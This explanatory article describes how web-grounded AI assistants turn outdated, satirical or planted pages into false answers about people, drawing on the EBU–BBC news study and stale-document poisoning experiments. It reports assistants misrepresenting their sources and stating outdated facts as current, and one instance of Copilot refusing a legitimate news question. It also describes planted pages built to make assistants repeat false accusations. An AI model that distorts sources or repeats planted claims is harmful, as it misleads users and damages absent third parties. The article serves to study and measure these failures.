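# Outdated, satirical and planted web pages in AI answers about people

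## How assistants answer questions about people from web pages

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web before they answer a question. The language model behind the assistant receives text from a handful of pages and writes its reply from that text, usually with links. This is called a grounded answer. A closed-book answer comes only from what the model learned in training. In a guide for website owners, Google describes grounding as a way to improve the "quality, accuracy, and freshness" of AI responses, and it does help with questions about last week's news. But it also means that a false statement on a web page can pass straight into the answer. When the question is about a person, that statement might be an outdated claim that she holds some office, a joke about her, or a made-up accusation.

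The problem is older than chatbots. In the 2010s Google began to place a featured snippet, a single passage extracted from a web page, above its list of links, and its voice assistant read such passages aloud as the answer. In March 2017 the BBC reported that Google had answered the question of whether Barack Obama was planning a coup with a passage from a conspiracy site suggesting that he might be. The snippet copied its source accurately, but the claim was false, and Obama had left office on schedule that January. Still, the snippet was a single passage with its page's address beneath it on the screen, whereas chat assistants and AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google now shows above its search results, merge several pages into new sentences.

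### From the question to the link

Suppose a user asks an assistant about Jane Doe, an invented architect who once sat on her town's council: "Who is Jane Doe, and what is she known for?" *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system usually works. It rewrites the question into search queries, fetches candidate pages, reranks them, and has a language model write an answer from the selected passages. At every step, the system can lose information that a careful reader would use to judge a page. The scoring rubric in *SourceBench* (2026) includes examples of such information, such as how fresh the page is, whether it has a named, accountable author, and who owns the site. For questions about people, a reader would also need to consider whether the author was joking.

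An assistant doesn't search the web for every question about a person. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, including facts about people that might have changed, and answers directly from stable knowledge. A question about Jane Doe would probably trigger a search, but one about a medieval king might not. If the assistant doesn't search, it answers from its training, and the reader has no page to inspect. The model may never have had the page's origin either. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of training data, points out that the outlet's identity is lost when developers reduce their training data to plain text.

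If the assistant does search, it rarely searches for exactly what the user typed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the queries that ChatGPT issued between March and July 2026. In the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 settings, they never saw a query that repeated the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, more than two thirds of the runs in these settings searched only in English, which seems a poor way to find someone covered only by the local press. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed questions about broadband and business software through a small ChatGPT model. Its queries kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of them and a brand the user had not named to 28%. Nobody has published the same count for questions about people, but similar rewriting could turn the question about Jane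 Doe into "Jane Doe architect 2026", which would narrow the search to one of many Jane Does before the assistant had seen any pages.

The assistant then retrieves pages. In the GPT-5.5 runs that Jiang and colleagues observed, the search returned about 23 main candidate pages per question, and the system selected 6.5 as references. Over twenty repeats of the same question, about 45% of the candidate addresses appeared only once. The model receives each result as a small record. In Anthropic's tool, this record contains the address, title, content and "page age", defined as when the site was last updated. It has no field for genre or for the author's relation to Jane Doe.

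A web page's date can be missing or misleading. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) looked for dates in hidden metadata, structured fields and visible text, and still needed a category for pages with no usable date. Where a date exists, it may reflect a change to the site's layout rather than to the ten-year-old biography on the page. A collection date records when somebody saved a page and doesn't show when the facts on it last changed, but it can still affect a model's answer. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models two revisions of the same Wikipedia page, each with its collection date, then swapped the dates without changing the text. Agreement with the later revision's answer fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across 595 pages. Instructing the models to ignore collection dates did not remove the effect.

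The system then ranks the pages it has found. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages that its search placed first and 3.5% of those at places 11 to 20. Rank correlated more with closeness in meaning to the query than with shared words, though neither explained much of it. Some rerankers also score credibility, but their operators do not publish how, and platforms differ widely in the sites they favour. Recency is a weak signal. Jiang and colleagues tested how well publication date separated cited from uncited candidates, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and got 0.482 for one setting and 0.535 for the other. An eight-year-old profile of Jane Doe may therefore be nearly as likely to be cited as last month's news once the search has returned it.

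Ranking often works on passages instead of whole pages. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) explains that generative search systems commonly split a document into chunks and score each chunk against the query separately, while the structural information belongs to the document as a whole. A humour label is easiest to lose at this step, because the word "satire" is in the masthead, on the "About" page or above the column, while the straight-faced sentence about Jane Doe is in the fourth paragraph. A correction at the foot of an article can also be lost, as can an author's note disclosing that he once ran against her for the council. Cited snippets have little room for the surrounding page, since fewer than one in five of those that Jiang and colleagues measured reached 500 characters, roughly 80 words.

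When the model writes its answer, it adds material from memory. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46% of the brands that ChatGPT brought up unprompted were not named on any cited page. A site's name may not influence the answer much, even when the model still has it at this stage. Chen and Koudas hid or revealed names in otherwise identical product descriptions and compared the change in the model's rankings with the change from asking again. Revealing the brands changed the rankings 2.1 times as much as asking again for ChatGPT's model and 3.3 times as much for Gemini's. Revealing the publishers of the source texts changed them only 1.3 and 1.6 times as much. These tests used small models and commercial questions, and the name of a famous satirical site might well have more effect.

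Finally, the assistant links to its sources. A citation from Anthropic's tool includes the address, the title and at most 150 characters of the cited text. In the help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns that results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises users to open the source and check its date. This advice is sound because the page itself still has its masthead, date and byline. But users have to click the link, and *Web search in Latin America* (2026) notes that users of language models are less likely than users of search engines to do so, or even to see which sources the reply used.

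### Faithful answers that are false

A faithful answer matches its source, whether or not the source is true. Many researchers test for this using the definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s, understood as of a particular time, is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

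Suppose that the town council's website still lists Jane Doe as deputy mayor, two years after she left. "According to the council's website, Jane Doe is deputy mayor" passes the test, even though she no longer holds the post. This is intended, because Rashkin and colleagues explicitly avoid judging whether statements are true. They leave the quality of the source to a separate measure and note that a real system may select its sources for trustworthiness. The team behind GopherCite, a 2022 model that supported its answers with verbatim quotations, similarly warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) repeats this warning.

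A link therefore shows, at best, where a claim came from, and often it doesn't show even that. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 11,200 questions from expert forums and compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages they cited. In 30.6% of cases the sentence distorted its source or had no basis in it. In 27.1% the page was of an unsuitable type for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable pages only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its pages 42.3% of the time; for Claude Haiku the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A language model did the grading, though it agreed well with human annotators on samples. A suitable type of page can also be wrong, as the council's website is. Still, the results suggest that making an assistant more faithful to its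 pages will not by itself give it better ones, and a more faithful assistant will repeat a false page more exactly.

Pages can be false in several ways, and each calls for a different check. A stale source, such as the council's website, was correct when written but no longer is. A satirical source is written as a joke or fiction by someone who does not expect to be believed, such as a column reporting that Jane Doe wants to replace the town's buses with camels. A planted source is published so that search engines or assistants will repeat a false claim. For example, a business rival might set up what looks like a local news site and falsely report that the architects' professional body has expelled Jane Doe. A reliable date would expose the stale page, and a satire label, if it has survived, would expose the satirical one. The planted page probably has a fresh date and a sober tone, so the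 signs that it is false are the author's interest in the claim or the lack of any independent report.

Two other errors look the same on the screen. In the first, often called hallucination, an assistant may credit Jane Doe, an architect, with a national prize that no page mentions. Anyone who opens the link can catch this. In the second, the assistant may find a true report that a dentist called Jane Doe, two towns away, lost her licence, and attach it to the architect. The link leads to an accurate page, so a reader will notice the mix-up only if the page gives a job or a town and the reader knows it is the wrong one. An automatic faithfulness check has the same difficulty when the passage contains only the name.

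### Why people are a hard case

Most people have few web pages about them, and many of those pages are directory entries or passing mentions. A data void is a query for which the web has few pages or only poor ones. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives an example about a person who did not exist. In January 2025 Russian state media circulated a fabricated report that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine. Searches for the name had previously turned up only an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States, so there was little other information about it, and the You.com and Meta chatbots repeated the report as fact. Denmark's Defence Command said that several of its employees have that name but none is connected with the story. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product against such claims, but the Defence Command's denial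 does not depend on that commercial interest.

Chen and Koudas's data on companies give some support for this point. When a cited third-party page named a small software vendor, the odds that ChatGPT's answer also named the vendor were 39.7 times higher. For large broadband companies, which the model already knew from training, the odds were 4.2 times higher. These are associations, and they concern companies rather than people. But Jane Doe surely resembles the small vendor more than the large company, and a page that names her may supply most of the answer. For a head of government, there are usually thousands of other pages to counter a false one.

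Facts about people also change without anyone updating the pages, as when people leave a job or office, marry, divorce or die. Criminal charges are the worst case. For example, a local paper may report that police have charged Jane Doe with theft, and prosecutors may drop the case a year later without any reporter covering it. The old article is still accurate about that day, but an answer based on it alone leaves the reader believing something false. Preferring newer pages would not help, because no newer page about the case exists.

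The person harmed by a false answer is usually not part of the conversation. An employer or landlord who reads a false accusation against Jane Doe may have no reason to doubt it, and she never sees it. She could ask the assistant the same question herself, but she might get an accurate answer on the same day that the landlord gets a false one. When Chen and Koudas ran the same questions through ChatGPT's model twice in one day, the pages cited in the two runs overlapped by only 15%.

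## Naming a dead pope as the current one: outdated facts in a 2025 test of four assistants

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. At the end of May, journalists at European public broadcasters asked AI assistants who the pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered Francis at least once.

The question was one of 30 in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, collected about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search.

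### How the journalists scored the answers

The organisers drew the 30 questions from real audience searches, choosing those that the most broadcasters had covered. Each broadcaster put them to the free version of every assistant, in a new chat each time, and some added local questions. The questions began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

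Then 271 journalists judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising, which here means adding a slant that the cited article lacks. The possible ratings were no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists went by the facts on the day of the answer, so later news didn't count against an assistant. Project teams afterwards checked that there was evidence for every significant issue. The report doesn't describe a similar check of answers that the journalists had passed, so some errors probably went unnoticed.

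Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Accuracy problems, including misquotation, were significant in 20%. The last two columns below come from the counts in the report's appendix.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy, leaving out quotations | Context |
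| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing issues drops from 31% to 18%. Gemini linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers, which counted as a significant sourcing issue in the study. It also often credited the broadcaster in the text but linked to another source, and the EBU and BBC suspect that the opening request for the broadcaster's sources encouraged this. But Gemini had the fewest significant issues with factual accuracy of the four assistants.

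The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Even these few refusals may not have been admissions that the evidence was thin. In the one the report reproduces, Copilot treated a heavily covered Norwegian criminal case as "off-limits", apparently because the subject had set off a safety filter.

The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevents judges from favouring one of the four, but they could still be harsh on all of them. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, and the study was not designed to separate differences in the assistants' language skills from differences in the judging. The judges' strictness matters a good deal for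 a criterion like context, but much less for the name of the pope, on which strict and lenient judges would agree.

The models tested are also out of date. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI had already changed its free default by the time the report appeared. The BBC's own answers give some idea of the trend, since it had run a similar test in December 2024. The share of those answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in six months. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and did not fall at all for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The earlier test used paid versions of three of the assistants, so a like-for-like comparison might show more improvement.

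In its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU mentioned plans to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No second round seems to have appeared yet. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures at an event in Geneva in July 2026. The same article reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's yearly survey use chatbots for news, up from the 7% that the EBU had quoted the year before. So more people are relying on newer assistants, but nobody has published those assistants' error rates on these questions.

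### Three answers about the pope

On 28 May ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle, in Swedish, that Francis "is the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church". It linked this sentence to a page on Yle's own site. It linked the next sentence, about his election in 2013, to the English Wikipedia article on Yle, which is irrelevant to the question.

A companion document, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), adds that the correct information was available in the cited source, presumably the Yle page. If so, the page wasn't out of date. The model may have misread it, or it may have written the answer from its training data and attached a link. ChatGPT's search may also have supplied an older copy of the page than the one the journalists later opened. The broadcasters saved the answers and the addresses of the sources, but the report mentions no record of the text the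 assistants received, and without one nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

Copilot gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS a stranger answer on 30 May. It named Francis as the current pope and then added that he "died on April 21, 2025", citing the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis for both statements. The date of death can hardly have come from training, because developers normally finish collecting training data months before a model goes into use. The search had therefore given the model at least some up-to-date text. The words "current pope" could have come from training or from a sentence in the article that no editor had changed yet. Either way, the model did not use the date of death to correct the claim.

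Gemini also told NOS, on 29 May, that Francis was the pope. It gave no link, and recommended searching the NOS website for articles about "Pope Francis". It seems to have answered from its training data without searching, since any data from before 21 April would have shown Francis as pope. But Gemini left out links so often in this study that a missing link is only weak evidence that it hadn't searched.

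An old page is therefore not the most likely cause of any of these errors, even though they look like typical examples of that problem. ChatEurope (2026), a European media project, describes a similar difficulty with its news chatbot, which answers only from its partners' articles. Its team says accuracy was a bigger challenge than connecting the articles to the system, because the model had to rely on those articles and not on its general knowledge. This is the team's account of its own product, and it gives no error rates.

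It is hard to say how common the pope error was, because the EBU and BBC name three wrong answers without giving a total. There were 92 possible answers, from four assistants and 23 sets of questions (Yle ran two). The EBU and BBC also list the six questions that most often led to significant issues other than sourcing, and the six that least often did. The pope question is on neither list, so somewhere between 18% and 38% of the answers to it had such issues. The share that named the wrong man could be a good deal lower, because those issues include other kinds of error.

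The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* incorrectly dates ChatGPT's mistake to "several months after his death", but the gap was 37 days.

### Old pages and current pages

The assistants also presented other former officials as still in office. In an answer to Germany's Deutsche Welle, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general. Gemini named Paul Van Tigchelt as justice minister in an answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The report doesn't list the pages behind these answers, so their origin is as uncertain as that of the pope answers.

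The clearest examples of outdated sources concern other subjects. In an answer for Canada's CBC, Copilot gave NATO's membership as 30 countries, excluding Sweden. It cited a 2023 CBC article, accurately according to the EBU's toolkit, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. In an answer for the BBC, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and linked to a BBC page from 2006. A newer page could have corrected both answers. It would have been less help with Gemini's answer for Radio France, which treated Donald Trump's re-election as only a possibility even though the White House page it cited had the correct information.

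The EBU and BBC confirm that both kinds of error occurred but don't count them separately. To tell them apart, researchers need to choose the page and check beforehand what the model answers without it, as they do in controlled tests of outdated documents. The broadcasters set out to observe ordinary use and also found other problems, such as Gemini reporting a satirical radio segment about Elon Musk as fact.

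### Outdated facts about private people

The shared questions dealt with news of worldwide interest, so the people in them were popes, presidents and billionaires. When something changes in their lives, hundreds of new pages appear within hours. Whether any appear about a private person depends on what has changed and whether anyone has a reason to publish it.

Jobs and offices are the easier case because the employer usually announces a successor, but the announcement may not help with a question about the person who left. The council's news page, for example, names the new deputy mayor but may not mention Jane Doe, the invented architect who used to hold the post. Someone asking who the deputy mayor is could find that page, but a question about Jane Doe would lead to the old page with her name on it. The pope question was easier in this respect because it asked about the office.

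Facts about health, money and family are harder to check because, as with dropped charges, there may be no newer page to find. Couples may announce a wedding in the local paper, but rarely a divorce. An appeal for help with medical bills can stay online long after the patient has recovered, and a bankruptcy notice can stay up after the debts are gone.

Announcements of future events go out of date on a known day. In June 2025, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that two NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February", though they were already home. The mistake didn't harm the astronauts, but a similar one about a trial date could leave a reader thinking that an acquitted person is still waiting for a verdict.

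An arrest report that nobody updated after an acquittal or dropped charges is the most damaging kind of outdated page, and it is also hard to classify. Suppose the dropped theft charge against Jane Doe dates from 2023. If an assistant answers that she is facing a theft charge, the statement is false and fits the EBU toolkit's category of out-of-date information. If it answers that police charged her with theft in 2023, the statement is true but omits a material detail, which is a separate category in the toolkit. A journalist scoring that answer would notice the omission only if they knew how the case ended. A cautious assistant would probably give the second answer, but an employer might well reject her because of either one.

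The EBU and BBC report no answer in which an assistant repeated an old arrest report about someone whom a court had since acquitted or prosecutors had stopped pursuing. They had little chance of finding one because their questions were about world news. The closest example concerns Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction judges quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT correctly presented him as exonerated, but it wrongly said that police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration. The BBC article it cited made clear that the new investigation had begun during the appeal. The BBC journalist who scored the answer called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

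Sullivan's exoneration was national news, so a search for his name was likely to find it. Someone with a dropped theft charge has no such coverage. The ChatEurope team found that its chatbot answers best when the question includes a specific topic, place and period. With a more general question, the chatbot is more likely to use articles from a different period than the user had in mind. People usually ask about a person with a question like "Who is Jane Doe?", which includes no period. Asking how her 2023 theft case ended would be more likely to turn up the outcome, but an employer would have to know about the case to ask.

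## An experiment in which one outdated document overturns a correct answer

Controlled tests can show whether an old document, rather than the model's training, caused a wrong answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked language models the same questions with and without an outdated document in the prompt. Two small models lost about a third of their correct medical answers when the prompt included the old document, and about 70% when it also told them to follow the document. The questions cover medicine, law, software and online platform rules, but not people, so the results apply to answers about people only by analogy.

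### Questions whose correct answer has changed

The test set has 317 questions (87 on medicine, 100 on law, 60 on software and 70 on platform policy), each with an answer that used to be correct and a different one that is correct now. In one example from Ahmed and colleagues, doctors once routinely prescribed beta blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped well, but the guidance has since changed. In another, American judges deferred for forty years to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws, until the Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024.

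For every question, the researchers prepared two documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer. Both draw on official sources that carry a date. The old documents are outdated but not falsified, although the paper's title uses the word "poisoning".

The document in the prompt is a single line with a year and a recommendation, without a surrounding article. In the main experiment, the prompt also contains no second document that disagrees. This keeps the comparison clean, but a real web page would offer more clues to its age, and a real search would usually return several pages.

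GPT-4o sorted the models' free-text answers into current, old and unclear. It matched the final human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200 answers, but on only 84% of those about platform policy. The two human annotators had agreed on just 76% before a third person settled their disagreements. The rates below could therefore be off by a few points, which would have little effect on the larger differences.

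### Counting only the answers that were correct at first

Models often get these questions wrong without any help. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered only 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly with no document. If it gave the old answer to one of the other 36 after reading an old document, the document might have changed nothing. Ahmed and colleagues therefore leave those questions out. Their first measure, P, is the share of correct answers that an old document overturns:

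P = W / N

Here N is the number of questions the model answered correctly with no document, and W is the number of those it no longer answered correctly once it had the old document. In one version of the test, N was 51 and W was 39 for Qwen2.5-7B, so P was 39/51, or 76%.

P is close to an adoption rate, the share of cases where a model repeats the false claim in a document it was given. The two differ because W also includes unclear answers. The difference seems small, because in one set of medical answers, 33 of Qwen's 36 failures and 32 of Llama's 35 repeated the old recommendation.

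Counting this way makes models harder to compare, because each is scored on its own set of questions. A model that answers more questions correctly keeps more of the difficult ones in its set, and its confidence in those answers may be lower. A higher P therefore doesn't prove that one model is more easily misled than another.

Ahmed and colleagues tested, in medicine, whether adding any text would lead models to answer wrongly. They gave the models the current document instead of the outdated one, and no answer that had been correct became wrong.

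### How often the old document won

The comparison with the fewest complications used medical questions and two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). When a plain header gave the document's year and the models had no instruction about how to use the document, P was 30% for Llama and 37% for Qwen. When the researchers told the models to follow the document "if it conflicts with prior knowledge", P rose to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

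Developers have good reason to write instructions like that one, though it may sound contrived. An assistant that relied on its training over its search results would give outdated answers about recent news.

When the old document was labeled "most current" in its header, Qwen's rate without the instruction rose from 37% to 61%, while Llama's rose only from 30% to 34%. With the instruction in the prompt, the label made no detectable difference.

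The table gives P for four models in all four subjects. The prompts included both the instruction to follow the document and the "most current" label, so the results show how the models behave under strong pressure to comply.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
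| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |

The rates run from 17% to 91%, and the larger models are not consistently safer. With a plain header and no instruction, the two small models lost between 15% and 44% of their correct answers in the three subjects other than medicine. Correct answers about software were overturned least often, perhaps because the models saw so much code in training that this knowledge is harder to override, but the experiment doesn't test that.

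The models followed the document just as readily when it was right. In medicine, with the same instruction, the current document corrected 97–100% of the answers that six open models had got wrong on their own. Developers therefore can't simply train models to distrust documents, because the same tendency to follow a document that leads a model to repeat an old guideline also lets a new guideline correct its outdated training.

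GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, failed 74 of the 83 medical questions it had first answered correctly, or 89%. Ahmed and colleagues don't say explicitly which instruction it received. The comparable results for the other models come from prompts that ordered them to follow the document, so this one probably does too, and it would be wrong to compare it with the 30% and 37%. GPT-5.5 did better in other fields, failing 12 of 46 such questions in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

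Asking a model whether a document is out of date doesn't solve the problem either. In separate prompts, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 old medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so it did not reliably distinguish between them. In the follow-up test, it still failed on 35 of the 53 questions, all of which it could answer correctly without a document. Qwen2.5-7B called most of the old documents "uncertain" but still mostly followed them.

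### Old Wikipedia passages, including some about people

An earlier, independent study, *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), includes at least some questions about people. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, generated questions from the facts that had changed, and tested models on 10,000 of them. One question asks who is Master of the Horse, a ceremonial post in the British royal household that had passed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde. The reported results cover the whole set, with no separate figure for questions about people.

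Ouyang and colleagues asked models about changes too recent for them to know about and instructed them to reply "Unsure" when in doubt. With no documents, the three main models declined 62–97% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 2–29%. With one outdated passage and one irrelevant passage, they gave wrong answers to 71–83%. Ahmed and colleagues saw correct answers become false, while Ouyang and colleagues mostly saw false answers replace abstentions, meaning refusals to answer or admissions that the evidence is too thin. False answers in place of abstentions are the more likely danger for people whom models know little about.

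The prompts also gave the current date, showed when each passage was last modified, and asked for up-to-date answers. These measures did not prevent the errors, and could hardly have done so when the outdated passage was the only relevant one. The old passage about the Master of the Horse was dated 1 June 2024, five months before the date in the prompt, so a careful person would probably have believed it too.

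A search often returns old and current pages together. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected Google results for 458 questions and had trained annotators look for disagreements. For 62 of the questions, the pages disagreed because some were out of date. The researchers had picked questions likely to cause conflicts, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is across all searches.

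Models answer much more accurately when they have the current page along with the outdated one, but the outdated page still does harm. In Ouyang and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly from a current passage and two irrelevant ones. Adding the outdated passage lowered this to 81%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the drop was from 77% to 54%. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama-3.1-70B did best with the newest passage first, and Qwen2.5-7B with the newest last.

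### A document's date and its period of validity

A document's date shows when someone wrote or changed it, while its period of validity is the time during which its claim is true. A guideline from 2019 may still apply in 2026, but a list of ministers from March may be wrong by April. To know that a document has expired, a reader needs to know when the facts changed, and an old page won't include that date unless someone knew it in advance or added it later.

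Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models can make this distinction. They chose 50 changes for which official sources show clearly when the old rule stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document and the same question, and chose between the old answer and the new one. It did this twice, once with the date of the question set before the rule changed and once with the date set after. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same. Their second measure, G, is the drop in use of the document once it has expired:

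G = R(valid) − R(expired)

R(valid) is the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer while that answer was still correct, and R(expired) is the share on which it did so afterwards. A hypothetical model that chose the old answer 45 times out of 50 before the change and 38 times out of 50 afterwards would have a G of 0.90 − 0.76, or 0.14. A perfect model would score 1. A model that ignored the date would score 0, whether it always followed the document or never did.

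The researchers also ran two versions that stated when the document stopped applying, one in a sentence and one in a small table.

| Model | G, dates alone | G, end stated in a sentence | G, end stated in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the models hardly changed their answers. Once it stated that the old answer was no longer valid, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new one in all 50 cases in both formats, and Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases in one format and all 50 in the other. The small models improved much less.

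The low scores in the first column are less damning than they look, because with dates alone, nothing in the prompt indicates that the rule has changed. A model that didn't learn of the change in training has no good reason to disregard the document. When the prompt also states when the document stopped being valid, the model only has to compare two dates.

Measurements inside the large models fit this reading. Ahmed and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of the question's date from the "still valid" prompt into the "expired" one, and the model's preference moved most or all of the way back to the old answer. Some of the components involved also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. The tests used only 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched answers on them. They still suggest that large models can apply an expiry date when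 they have one, though web pages about people rarely include it.

### Ranking newer documents first

A search system could try to keep old documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues built an index with one current and two outdated documents per question, and ranked the documents by this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity is how close the document is in meaning to the question. Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1. Replacement is 1 if the text has explicit wording about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

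Compared with ranking by similarity alone, this reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were correct. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, and the smallest of the four reductions could be due to chance. For GPT-4o in medicine, the rate fell from 62% to 53%. These rates appear to cover all 187 medical and legal questions, including those the models got wrong with no document, so they are not values of P.

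That is a modest gain, since more than half of the answers were still wrong in every case. The formula may be part of the reason, because in an index that spans 20 years, a document two years newer than its rival gains only 0.05 points from recency, and a slightly closer match in wording can cancel that. In a simpler, idealised test with correct dates, a recency rule cut the overturned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. Ahmed and colleagues don't treat that result as a realistic estimate.

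Favouring new pages more strongly also has a drawback. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine rank older documents lower, an outdated document appeared in the top five results for 50% of questions instead of 88%. But the current document also appeared less often, for 70% of questions instead of 87%.

All of this assumes the dates are right. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the dates, three of the four gains shrank to between 1 and 4 points and the fourth became a small loss. When they supplied wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any subject, which was worse than ignoring dates.

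A newer date can influence how language models rank a web page, even though it may mean only that someone changed the page's layout. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to search passages and asked seven models, the newest from 2024, to rank the passages by relevance. All seven ranked passages higher when they had newer dates, and the average date of the top ten moved forward by as much as 4.78 years. Commercial assistants may not have this bias, since ChatGPT's citations showed hardly any preference for newer pages in the data that Jiang and colleagues collected.

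### The same test for an office-holder

No one seems to have published this experiment on office-holders. For example, researchers could ask a model whether Anne Hidalgo, who left office on 28 March 2026, is the mayor of Paris, and show it a line from 2025 that correctly gave her that title.

To measure P, researchers would need models whose training data included the news of her departure. They would keep the models that correctly answered no, show them the old line, and count how many changed their answer. To measure G, they would show the same line with the question dated 1 March and then 1 May 2026. In the final version, they would add that her term ended on 28 March. A real test would need hundreds of questions, and one politician provides only one.

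Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) have already collected suitable cases in *BlindToChange*. They took 751 terms of office that ended between February and June 2026, including Hidalgo's, from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and used them to test AI systems that could search the live web. When asked directly whether a person still held the post, six systems using their own search tools at a high reasoning setting answered correctly 90% to 99.5% of the time. Other questions depended on who held the post without asking about it directly, such as which mayors of European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. On these, the same systems avoided recommending the former office-holder in 72% to 94% of cases.

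These results are encouraging for direct questions about prominent people. They don't show how often an old page caused the remaining errors, because the researchers did not control which pages the systems found. In many failures, the system never searched for the change. Phukan and colleagues also note that a search for someone's recent activities often returns events from before the change, which can suggest that the person is still in office.

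Information about who holds an office may be easier to handle than medical guidelines, because many terms have a fixed end and a page could state its period of validity when it is published. But a resignation or death can end a term early, and a model that relied on the stated end date would then give a wrong answer with confidence.

P would be undefined for Jane Doe, the invented former deputy mayor, because no model would know from training that she had left, so N would be zero. Researchers would have to start with cases where the model abstained, as Ouyang and colleagues mostly did, and count how often the council's old page changed "I don't know" to a false answer.

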